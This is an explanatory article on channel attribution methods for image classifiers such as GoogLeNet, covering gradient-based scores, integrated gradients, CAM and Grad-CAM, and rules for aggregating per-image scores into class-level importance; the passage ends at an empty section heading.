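# Channel attribution scores on one input and the importance of channels for a class

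## What does a channel's attribution score on one image measure?

Channel attribution is a family of methods for explaining what an image classifier computed from a particular picture. A typical classifier contains thousands of internal feature detectors, called channels. An attribution method gives each channel a number that estimates how much it raised or lowered the classifier's score for a chosen label, such as "Labrador retriever", on that picture. People who use these methods often want to know which channels matter for Labrador retrievers in general, but the scores from one picture are not enough on their own to determine that.

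### Channels, activation maps and logits

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and puts out one number for every label on a fixed list. Many such networks are convolutional: their layers slide small filters across the picture, or across the previous layer's output, and apply the same filter at every position. A filter that responds to floppy ears therefore responds to them wherever they appear. Its output is a two-dimensional grid of responses. The detector with its grid is a *channel*, the grid is the channel's *activation map*, and a single entry in the grid is an *activation*. (Some papers say "filter" or "unit" for a channel.)

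Early work on channel attribution often uses GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed in *Going deeper with convolutions* to sort images of 224 by 224 pixels into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One of its later layers, inception (4d), has four parallel branches with 112, 288, 64 and 64 channels, or 528 in total. Each channel has an activation map of 14 by 14 positions, so one photograph yields 103,488 activations at this layer. None of them is negative, because the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A linear layer at the end of the network produces 1,000 raw class scores, called *logits*, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

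### Activation times gradient

Write $a_{k,p}(x)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ on image $x$, and $z_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$. The gradient $\partial z_c/\partial a_{k,p}$ is the rate at which the logit would rise if that one activation rose slightly while the rest of the layer stayed fixed. The simplest attribution score multiplies the two and adds up the products over the channel's positions:

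$$s_k(x)=\sum_{p} a_{k,p}(x)\,\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial a_{k,p}}$$

For each of the 528 channels in inception (4d), the score $s_k$ is a sum of 196 terms. It is a linear estimate, based on the current activations, of how much the logit would fall if channel $k$ were set to zero. The estimate is not exact because the logit is not a linear function of the layer's activations.

Suppose a channel responds at only two positions, with activations 3 and 1 and gradients 0.5 and −1. The products are 1.5 and −1, so the channel's score is 0.5. The products partly cancel, which makes a channel with strong effects in both directions look minor. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) splits the contributions inside ResNet-50, another standard classifier, into positive and negative parts before summing. In the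 earlier layers, the sizes of the two parts were strongly correlated within each channel, so a small net score there can hide large positive and negative contributions. The correlation faded deeper in the network. Summing over positions remains normal practice. For example, *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (November 2026) presents a method that weights activation maps with gradients and local contrast, then sums each map to get the channel's importance.

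The extrapolation also depends on the *baseline*, the state that represents the channel's absence. Activation times gradient uses zero. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of a different type of image network, multiplies the gradient by the activation minus its mean, so its baseline is the unit's average activation. A unit that is equally active on every picture can get a large score when the baseline is zero, but its score is zero when the baseline is its mean. The study also takes the absolute value, so its top units include ones that suppress the class.

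### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

A well-known problem with gradients is that they can be zero even when the input has changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient gives $x$ a score of 0, although $x$ alone moved the output from 0 to 1. The paper's remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

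They wrote the method for pixels, with an all-black picture as the usual baseline. To apply it to channels, cut the network in two, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) does: $z_c(x)=G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the hidden layer's activations and $G$ computes the logit from them. With $\gamma(\alpha)$ a path through the space of activations, running from those of the baseline picture $x'$ at $\alpha=0$ to those of the real picture at $\alpha=1$, channel $k$ gets

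$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x)=\sum_{p}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_{k,p}}\,\frac{d\gamma_{k,p}}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used the chain rule to trace each pixel's attribution through the hidden units, and called the attribution flowing through a unit its conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance equals the integral above when $\gamma$ is the path the activations take as the picture fades in from black. Their proof also yields a way to estimate the integral with little compute, which is to fade the picture in over $n$ steps, multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the activation since the previous step, and add up the products. Melander and colleagues use 10 steps. Other paths between the same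 endpoints, such as a straight line through activation space, generally divide the attribution among channels differently.

Whatever the route, integrated gradients satisfy *completeness*: the scores of all the channels in a layer add up to $z_c(x)-z_c(x')$. If the Labrador logit is 12 on the photograph and 1 on the black picture, the 528 scores at inception (4d) sum to 11. Activation times gradient offers no such guarantee and can overshoot. Take a unit with value $y$ that feeds into $\max(y-1,0)$. At $y=1.1$ the output is 0.1, and the score is 1.1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues use this function to make the point but set $y$ just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the problem disappears.)

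Completeness guarantees an equality only for the layer's total, so a channel's score need not equal the effect of removing that channel. Shrikumar and colleagues stress that the equality breaks down when one removes only some of a layer's neurons. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, they found that integrated gradients predicted the effects of such removals no better than the gradient times the difference from baseline, with average errors within 0.3 per cent of each other. They warn against expecting the same result elsewhere, because saturation can make the simpler score inaccurate.

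### Channel attribution in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses the first of these scores, activation times gradient, in interactive diagrams of GoogLeNet. The usual explanation of a classifier's output at the time was a heatmap of important pixels. A heatmap adds up the scores of all the channels at each position, so it cannot separate the floppy-ear detector from the fur detector when both respond at the same spot. The paper instead adds up each channel's scores across all positions to answer the question "how much did each detector contribute to the final output?" Its diagram shows the channels that contributed most, each with a synthetic picture that activates it strongly. Pointing at a channel shows its activation map over the photograph and a list of the classes it supports there.

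An attribution score is specific to one image and one class. An example in the group's code library, Lucid, uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. It divides the activations at inception (4d) into six groups, each combining channels and positions, and scores each group for two logits. One group scores 3.75 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.51 for "tiger cat". Another scores −2.12 for "Labrador retriever" and 0.77 for "tiger cat". A third has negative scores for both, −1.20 and −1.98 respectively.

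Olah and colleagues wrote that summing attribution over positions or over channels is "extremely lossy and can miss important parts of the story", but that keeping every neuron separate would overwhelm the reader. They had two concerns about whether attributions can be trusted. The first is whether a neuron means roughly the same thing in different images. Many neurons in GoogLeNet seemed to, but some responded to mixtures such as cats and cars. The second is whether attribution itself is sound, since in a nonlinear network the credit depends on the path. They thought this was a minor problem between high-level features and the output, and not a problem between adjacent layers, where the mapping is close to linear.

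The article also says that a trustworthy diagram should not lead its users to wrong conclusions that the diagram never states. One such conclusion would be that the top channels for one picture of a Labrador are the most important channels for the Labrador class. Each diagram explains a single picture, and the article says its neuron groups would not work well if reused on another picture.

### Three meanings of "important for the class"

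*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global explanations, which concern the whole model. Importance for a class is between the two, and researchers have used the phrase for at least three different quantities.

The class-level measure closest to a single-image score is *average contribution*, the mean of $s_k(x)$ over the images with label $c$. Some variants count how often a channel matters instead of how much. For example, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) counts a channel as relevant to a class if its share of the layer's total score exceeds a threshold on a large enough fraction of the class's training images.

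*Accuracy loss* is the drop in the share of class-$c$ images that the network classifies correctly after the channel is removed, or ablated. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured it in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Removing one channel that responds to beds lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, while overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent.

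A channel's average contribution to a class can be a poor guide to how much accuracy drops when the channel is removed. For example, a fur channel might add 3 to the logit of every dog breed. Its average contribution to "Labrador retriever" is large, but removing it lowers the logits of Labrador and its closest rivals equally, so the breeds stay in the same order. In the extreme case, a channel raises every class's logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a neuron's mean contribution across all classes. Another channel might add just 0.5 to the Labrador logit and nothing to the golden retriever's. Its average contribution is small, but if the Labrador logit often leads by less than 0.5 on Labrador images, removing the channel would cause many of them to be misclassified.

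The remaining meaning of importance is *selectivity*, or how much more a channel matters to this class than to others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) computes selectivity from activations. Its index is $(\mu_c-\mu_{-c})/(\mu_c+\mu_{-c})$, where $\mu_c$ is a unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-c}$ is its mean activation over all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds to all classes alike, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. It doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the activation. A version for contributions would compare a channel's average score on the class with its average score on the other classes.

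A channel that contributes strongly to a class is not necessarily selective for it. Hesse and colleagues found that channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 passes their test of relevance for both "cauliflower" and "digital clock". *Sparse but Not Simpler* picks the 50 units with the largest scores for each class, then separately measures how well each unit distinguishes that class from the rest. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) points out that, in older work, Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity as a stand-in for importance, while Zhou and colleagues used the drop in per-class accuracy.

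A channel's score on one photograph estimates none of these quantities without a further assumption. The score on a randomly drawn Labrador picture equals the channel's average contribution on average, but a single draw is informative only if scores vary little within the class compared with the differences between channels. The score on a picture chosen because it makes a clear diagram need not be right even on average. To estimate accuracy loss, the score must predict how removing the channel changes the logits, and one must also know by how small a margin the network classifies the class's other pictures correctly. Selectivity depends on how the channel scores on other classes, and a Labrador photograph gives no information about its scores on photographs of beagles or buses. Listing the classes that the channel supports on the Labrador photograph doesn't provide this information, because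 the list compares logits on one image rather than scores on images from different classes.

### Measuring agreement between two images

To test whether scores carry over, one needs a way to compare the channel scores of two images. *Rank correlation*, in Spearman's version, compares the whole ordering. Rank the $n$ channels by score on each image, let $d_k$ be the difference between channel $k$'s two ranks, and compute (if there are no ties)

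$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed orderings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. If five channels rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one image and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the squared rank differences sum to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. The same statistic can compare scores from two sets of images. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) applies it to importance scores from two halves of a dataset.

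*Jaccard overlap* compares only the highest-scoring channels on each image. For the top ten, it is the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten that share five channels have an overlap of 5/15, or one third, even though half of each set matches. Two random sets of ten from 528 channels would have an overlap of about 0.01. The overlap depends on how many channels are in each set, so it means little without that number.

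Rank correlation and top-ten overlap can give conflicting results for the same pair of images. If most of the 528 channels score close to zero, their order is largely noise, which lowers the rank correlation even when both images have the same top ten. Two images can also have a high rank correlation across the layer's channels but share few of their top ten.

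## When must one image's scores match the class's, and when can they differ?

In the last convolutional layer of many networks, part of the answer is exact. GoogLeNet's last layer has 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel's activation map into a single number, and a linear layer computes the logits from those averages. Write $\bar a_k(x)$ for the average of channel $k$ over its $P$ positions, $w_{ck}$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for a constant:

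$$z_c(x)=b_c+\sum_k w_{ck}\,\bar a_k(x)$$

Each activation in channel $k$ enters the logit with weight $w_{ck}/P$, so the gradient is $w_{ck}/P$ on every image. Multiplying it by the activations and adding up over positions gives the attribution score:

$$s_k(x)=w_{ck}\,\bar a_k(x)$$

A channel's weight for a class is the same for every image, but its average activation varies. Since a ReLU keeps the activations from being negative, a channel with a positive weight can never get a negative score. The order of the channels, however, can change from image to image. Suppose two channels have weights 2 and 1 for "Labrador retriever". On a photograph where their average activations are 1 and 0.5, they score 2 and 0.5. On another photograph, where the averages are 0.2 and 1.5, they score 0.4 and 1.5, so the second channel now ranks first.

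The choice of attribution method makes little difference in this layer. Setting channel $k$ to zero lowers the logit by exactly $w_{ck}\bar a_k(x)$, and integrated gradients with a zero-activation baseline give channel $k$ the same score along any path. Any difference between two images' scores must therefore come from their activations.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which uses this final layer to draw a heatmap whose value at position $p$ is $\sum_k w_{ck}\,a_{k,p}(x)$. These are the same products as in the channel scores, up to the factor $1/P$, but CAM sums them over channels instead of positions. The paper also ranks the channels for a class by their weights alone, without using an image. Detectors for dog faces and body fur ranked near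 the top for "Lakeland terrier", as did detectors for sofas, tables and fireplaces for "living room".

A ranking by weight applies to the whole class, but it is not a ranking by average contribution. A channel with weight 3 whose activation averages 0.1 over the class's images contributes 0.3 on average, less than a channel with weight 1 and an average activation of 0.5. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compare the final layer to a regression. They call the coefficients a "global" explanation of the model, and each coefficient times its input a "local" explanation of one prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the two words the other way round. They call the gradient local because it describes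 the effect of tiny changes around one input, and gradient times input global because it describes a feature's whole effect relative to a baseline. In their example, a model predicts capital in ten years as $1.05x_1+10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The second has the larger coefficient, but an investor who puts ten times as much money into the first will get slightly more from the first.

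Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed to extend CAM to other networks, replaces the weight with the average gradient over the channel's positions:

$$\alpha_k^c(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial a_{k,p}}$$

In a network with the pooled linear ending, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_{ck}/P$ on every image. Grad-CAM's channel weights at this layer therefore have a rank correlation of exactly 1 between two Labrador photographs, even if the photographs activate different channels. This agreement results from the architecture and gives no information about the photographs.

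Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as having this ending. The older AlexNet and VGG networks end with several fully connected layers instead. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with pooling and a single linear layer, then retrain the networks. The ImageNet error rate rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGG and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet.

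Some networks have a single linear layer with no pooling before it. Their gradients are still the same for every image, but each position has its own weight, so a channel's score depends on where its feature appears in the image. If a channel has weight 1 at one position and −1 at another, the same activation can raise or lower the logit depending on where it occurs. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to zero, so it gives the channel no weight in either case.

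All of this holds for logits only. The probability $p_c$ that the softmax computes has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \bar a_k}=p_c\Big(w_{ck}-\sum_j p_j w_{jk}\Big)$$

which depends on the image through the probabilities and shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, uses logits for that reason. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* differentiates the probability, so its channel weights can vary between images even in the final layer of a ResNet.

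### How much last-layer activations vary within a class

If every image of a class produced the same last-layer activations, one image's scores would equal the class's average contributions. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) found that networks can move towards this state. The researchers trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks classified almost all the training images correctly. The last-layer activations of each class's training images moved closer to the class mean, which is part of what the paper calls *neural collapse*.

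On large datasets, ordinary training stops well short of that limit. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) compares the typical distance of an image's activations from the class mean with the length of that mean. The ratio was about 0.00075 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but about 0.33 on ImageNet, a figure taken from Cui and colleagues (2024). The paper attributes the gap to the greater difficulty of ImageNet and to modern training's use of early stopping and random alterations of the images, both of which work against collapse. The spread also tends to be larger for classes that are harder for the network to classify, so a single image should be a worse guide to those classes.

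*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 after a standard amount of training on two smaller photograph datasets. The measure of collapse had values within an order of magnitude of each other on training and held-out images, so the lack of collapse was not limited to new images.

A ratio of 0.33 implies that the activation vectors of two random images from the class have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This similarity is high partly because activations are never negative, so even vectors from different classes point in broadly the same direction. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports that when Papyan and colleagues compared the spread within classes to the spread between class means, which leaves out this shared direction, the ratio on ImageNet was above 1. Neither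 ratio accounts for the weights $w_{ck}$, although even large variation in a channel barely affects the scores if its weight is near zero.

### Why the gradient changes in earlier layers

More ReLUs lie between an earlier layer and the logit, and each one passes a gradient only when its input is positive. For example, two channels in a small piece of a network, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, might determine the logit as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1-a_2)$. The table gives the results for two images. A negative fall means the logit rises when the channel is set to zero.

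| Activations $(a_1,a_2)$ | Logit | Activation times gradient, channels 1 and 2 | Fall in logit on removal, channels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 6 and −1 | 5 and −1 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −2 |

On the first image, the ReLU is on, the gradients are 2 and −1, and each score is close to the effect of removing its channel. On the second image, the ReLU's input is −1, so both gradients and both scores are zero. Yet removing channel 2 raises the logit from 0 to 2. Someone who saw only the second image would conclude that neither channel matters, although channel 1's average score over the two images is 3.

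Integrated gradients do not necessarily fix this. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the ReLU's input is never positive, so both channels score zero again. Completeness holds, because the logit is zero at both ends. Other paths can give different scores. Raising channel 1 first lifts the logit to 2, and then raising channel 2 brings it back to 0, so the scores are 2 and −2. Raising channel 2 first gives 0 and 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 1 and −1, the channels' *Shapley values*, which come from a game theory rule for dividing credit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, one version of which approximates Shapley values by treating positive and negative influences separately. The paper motivates this version with the function $\min(i_1,i_2)$, for which a simpler rule gives all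 the credit to the smaller input, although both matter.

Gradients also vanish when an output has reached its ceiling, as in the earlier example of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this *saturation* with two inputs whose sum raises the output until it reaches 1. Suppose the inputs are a floppy-ear channel and a fur channel. On a picture with an ear activation of 0.9 and no visible fur, the ear channel scores 0.9. On a picture where both activations are 1, both channels score zero. Removing either channel alone also changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1, so testing channels one at a time gives the same misleading result. Removing both lowers the output to 0, which shows that they matter. The ear channel's activation is similar on the two pictures, but its score differs because it also depends on the fur channel's activation.

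Grabska-Barwińska puts the general situation in a formula. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers add to their sums), a class's logit is $\sum_k w_{ck}(x)\,x_k$. This looks like the linear case, except that the weights now depend on the input. They stay constant only as long as the same ReLUs are on. Two images are therefore certain to have the same scores at an earlier layer if they have the same activations there. If their activations differ but switch on the same later ReLUs, they share gradients and can differ only as they would in the final layer. Otherwise, both factors of the score can change. (Max pooling, which passes on the largest activation in a neighbourhood, also has to select the same positions on both images.)

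Bias terms also complicate this, because they contribute to the logit but activation times gradient attributes none of it to them. On a photograph of a gazelle, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave the correct class a logit of 18.3, but the attribution scores summed to a negative number in many of its layers. After Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases and retrained the network, the scores in every layer summed to the new logit of 20.2. GoogLeNet depends much less on its biases. Setting them all to zero without retraining reduced its accuracy by no more than 1 per cent.

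### Splitting a score into a stable part and the rest

Outside the special cases, how closely one image's scores match the class's depends on how large the variation between images is compared with the differences between channels. To make this precise, fix a class and a layer and write the score as

$$s_k(x)=\mu_k+\delta_k(x)+\varepsilon_k(x)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the channel's average contribution over the class. The *image-specific deviation* $\delta_k(x)$ is the difference between the channel's actual contribution on this picture and that average, for instance because the dog faces away from the camera. The *method noise* $\varepsilon_k(x)$ is the part of the score that would change if it were recomputed on the same picture. Activation times gradient is deterministic, so it has no method noise in this strict sense. Methods that use random baselines do have it, as do methods that average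 over noisy copies of the picture, such as Smooth Grad-CAM++.

A deterministic score can also jump when the picture changes imperceptibly, and one might count these jumps as noise. In the earlier example of a unit that feeds into $\max(y-1,0)$, the score jumps from 0 to 1 as $y$ passes 1.

Let $\sigma_\mu^2$ be the variance of the class means $\mu_k$ across channels, and let $\sigma_\delta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variances of the other two terms, averaged over channels. *Repeatability* is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between channels:

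$$R=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_\delta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Now draw two images $x$ and $y$ from the class independently, and pick a channel at random. Its two scores share the term $\mu_k$ and nothing else. If the deviations and the noise average zero for every channel and are independent between the two images, the covariance of the scores is $\sigma_\mu^2$. Each score has variance $\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_\delta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, provided that the noise is uncorrelated with the deviation. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

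$$\mathrm{corr}\big(s_k(x),\,s_k(y)\big)=R$$

The covariance between one image's score and the class mean is also $\sigma_\mu^2$, but the class mean has a smaller variance, only $\sigma_\mu^2$, so

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(s_k(x),\,\mu_k\big)=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu\sqrt{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_\delta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}=\sqrt{R}$$

Suppose the three variances are 4, 5 and 1. Then $R$ is 0.4, so two images' scores correlate at about 0.4, and one image's scores correlate with the class means at about 0.63. The correlation between two images understates how well either one represents the class, because both images' deviations lower it. $R$ also determines how many images one must average to get a stable ranking.

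This is a standard result about measurement. Psychologists use results like it to judge how well one sitting of a test reflects a person's ability. It follows from the definitions and is not a finding about neural networks. $R$ has to be measured for each combination of network, layer, class and attribution method.

The formulas describe the average over many pairs of images. For a particular pair, they are a good approximation only if the layer has many channels whose deviations are largely independent. Channels often vary together. Two photographs of wet Labradors on a beach may share deviations, so their scores may correlate more strongly than $R$. Or all of one picture's scores in the layer may be multiplied by 1.5, perhaps because the dog fills the frame. This adds to $\sigma_\delta^2$ and lowers $R$, but it doesn't change the order of the channels or the correlation between the two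 images.

The correlation in these formulas is Pearson's, which uses the scores themselves and not their ranks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, Spearman's rank correlation is only slightly different, at about 0.38 for a Pearson correlation of 0.4. If a few scores are very large, the two can differ greatly. For example, suppose one channel in a layer of 528 has a class mean of 10, the others all have a mean of zero, and every channel's score varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then $R$ is about 0.68, almost entirely because of the one large channel. The order of the other 527 is random on each image, so the rank correlation is close to zero. The ten highest-scoring channels on two images will usually have only the large channel in common, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05.

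## How are scores from many images combined into one class score?

Suppose a layer has three channels, a class has four images, and an attribution method gives these scores for the class's logit:

| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | −8 | 2 | −8 | 2 |

On image 1 the channels come in the order A, B, C, and on image 2 in the order B, C, A. The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the two images have a rank correlation of −0.5. To get one ranking for the class, one needs a rule that turns each row into a single number. Such a rule is called an *aggregation* rule, and the common ones disagree about these three channels:

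| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 3.25 | 3 | −3 | A |
| Mean absolute value | 3.25 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Share of images with a positive score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A and B tie |
| Images in which the channel ranks first | 1 | 3 | 0 | B |

### Averaging the scores or their sizes

Most methods that score a feature's importance for a whole model average its scores on individual inputs, according to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024). For channel $k$ and the class's images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the signed mean is

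$$M_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_k(x_i)$$

The mean directly estimates the average contribution, $\mu_k$. A channel scores high if its total across images is large, even if most of that total comes from a few images. With integrated gradients, the mean also preserves completeness, meaning that the channels' means add up to the average rise in the logit above the baseline. No other rule in the table has this property.

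The signed mean doesn't show how a channel's scores vary across images. Channel A ranks first because of one image, and on the other three it contributes a third as much as B. A channel can also matter a great deal to a few images but look minor on average. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, averaged integrated gradients over photographs from a Mars rover, and warned that the average is diluted if a neuron acts strongly on some kinds of image and is inactive on most. Positive and negative scores also cancel, so C has a mean of −3 even though it raises the logit on half the images.

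Taking absolute values first prevents the cancellation:

$$U_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert s_k(x_i)\rvert$$

C now comes first with 5, because this rule gives high scores to large effects in either direction. The score no longer shows the direction, so a reader who sees only the 5 might think C supports the class most strongly, when on average it lowers the logit.

*AtP* (2024) presents a method for finding the parts of a language model that drive a behaviour. It averages the magnitudes of scores because signed scores often cancelled across inputs, which could make important parts look irrelevant. It measures this cancellation with a *cancellation ratio*, $1-\lvert M_k\rvert/U_k$, which is 0 when all of a channel's scores have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. A and B have a ratio of 0, and C has a ratio of 0.4. Reporting the ratio next to the mean would show which averages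 hide opposing effects.

Absolute values also keep noise from cancelling. If a channel's scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4, their signed mean tends to zero as images accumulate, but their mean absolute value tends to about 3.2. The channel then ranks above B, which contributes 3 to every image. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out a related problem in text classification, where summing noisy scores over all occurrences of a word can give a high total to a frequent but irrelevant word such as "the".

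One solution is to require a feature to score well under both rules. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, rank the input signals of a time series classifier once by $\lvert M_k\rvert$ and once by $U_k$. They cut each list where the scores level off and keep only the signals that remain in both. In the example, C ranks first by $U_k$ but ties for last by $\lvert M_k\rvert$. On real datasets the method removed 80 to 90 per cent of the data, and classifiers retrained on the rest were about as accurate as before. This supports using the combined rule to choose inputs. Hidden channels are a different case because the network stays fixed and the aim is to describe it.

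*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) compares the mean and the mean absolute value with a third rule, the variance. The paper combines attribution maps within one image, but the same formulas can also combine scores across images. The variances of A, B and C are 20.25, 0 and 33.3. B gets zero because its score is the same for every image. Variance across images is a poor measure of importance because it measures how much the scores differ.

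### Counting images

The share of images with a positive score is

$$P_k=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: s_k(x_i)>0\}$$

The rule depends on how consistent the sign of a channel's scores is and ignores their size. Channels A and B both get 1, as would a channel that added only 0.01 to the logit on every image. The rule is even weaker in a final layer followed by pooling and a linear layer, where $P_k$ only measures how often a channel with a positive weight is active.

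A top-$K$ count is the number of images on which the channel is among the $K$ highest-scoring:

$$T_k=\#\{i:\mathrm{rank}_k(x_i)\le K\}$$

With $K=1$, B gets 3 and A gets 1. This count is robust to extreme values, and would be the same if A's score on image 1 were 1,000 instead of 10. But it is sensitive to $K$. With $K=2$, A, B and C get 2, 4 and 2, so A and C tie, and a channel that always comes third still gets 0. The counts can also depend on whether channels are ranked by signed score or by absolute value. By absolute value, C comes first on image 3, and the top-1 counts for A, B and C become 1, 2 and 1.

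Counts and averages can both miss neurons that respond to only some of a class's images. *NeuCEPT* (2022) argues that the neurons with the highest class-wide attribution may behave alike on nearly all of the class's images, and so provide little information about how the network processes those images differently. In Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, it identifies a neuron that is active on only one of two groups of goldfish photographs, one showing single fish and the other showing shoals. The neuron was not among the most active for the class. Clustering the images before averaging is one way to find such neurons.

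### Averaging channel masks

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replaced the attribution score with the result of a search. For each image, they looked for a small set of the 528 channels in GoogLeNet's inception (4d) layer that was enough to keep the labelled class's logit from falling.

The search works with a *mask* $m$, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each channel and multiplies that channel's whole activation map. A value of 1 keeps the channel and a value of 0 removes it. For a budget of $a$ channels, the best mask is

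$$m_a=\underset{m}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;\; G\big(m\otimes H(x)\big)-\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m)-r_a\rVert^2$$

As before, $H$ and $G$ are the parts of the network up to this layer and after it. The vector $r_a$ consists of $528-a$ zeros followed by $a$ ones. The penalty compares it with the mask's values sorted in ascending order, which pushes $a$ of them towards 1 and the others towards 0 without specifying which channels to keep. The researchers optimised each mask for 300 steps and raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150. They used 21 budgets between 1 and 528 channels. An image's final mask is the one with the smallest budget for which the logit is at least as high as on the unmodified image.

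They did this for all the images in ImageNet's validation set, then averaged the masks of each class:

$$\bar m_{c,k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_k(x_i)$$

Under this rule, the channel with the highest average is the most important one for the class. Because the masks are nearly binary, a channel's average is close to the share of images whose mask keeps that channel. The average therefore behaves like a top-$K$ count in which $K$ varies from image to image.

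The number of channels in a mask, $K$, varies a lot. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* show a one-channel mask for a golden retriever and a 100-channel mask for a fireboat. Sizes also differ within a class. Two photographs of an abaya, a loose robe, needed 25 and 10 channels. The first photograph adds to the totals of 25 channels and the second to the totals of 10, so the first has more influence on the class average. Dividing each mask by its size before averaging would correct this.

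A mask also treats interchangeable channels differently from a score. If either of two channels is enough to preserve the logit, the smallest mask keeps only one of them. Tiny differences may determine which one it keeps, and the other looks unnecessary on that image. A one-channel mask also sets the other 527 channels to zero, which an ordinary photograph is unlikely to do. The remaining channel is sufficient in that state, but the network may not rely on it when all its channels are active.

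The evidence that the top channels belong to their classes is qualitative. Fong and colleagues displayed two of them, each with a synthetic picture of what the channel responds to and some example photographs, and judged the pictures "highly class-specific". They did not measure how often a class's top channel appeared in the masks of its individual images, how far ahead it was of the second-ranked channel, or how removing it affected the class.

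### Summit: counting the most active channels

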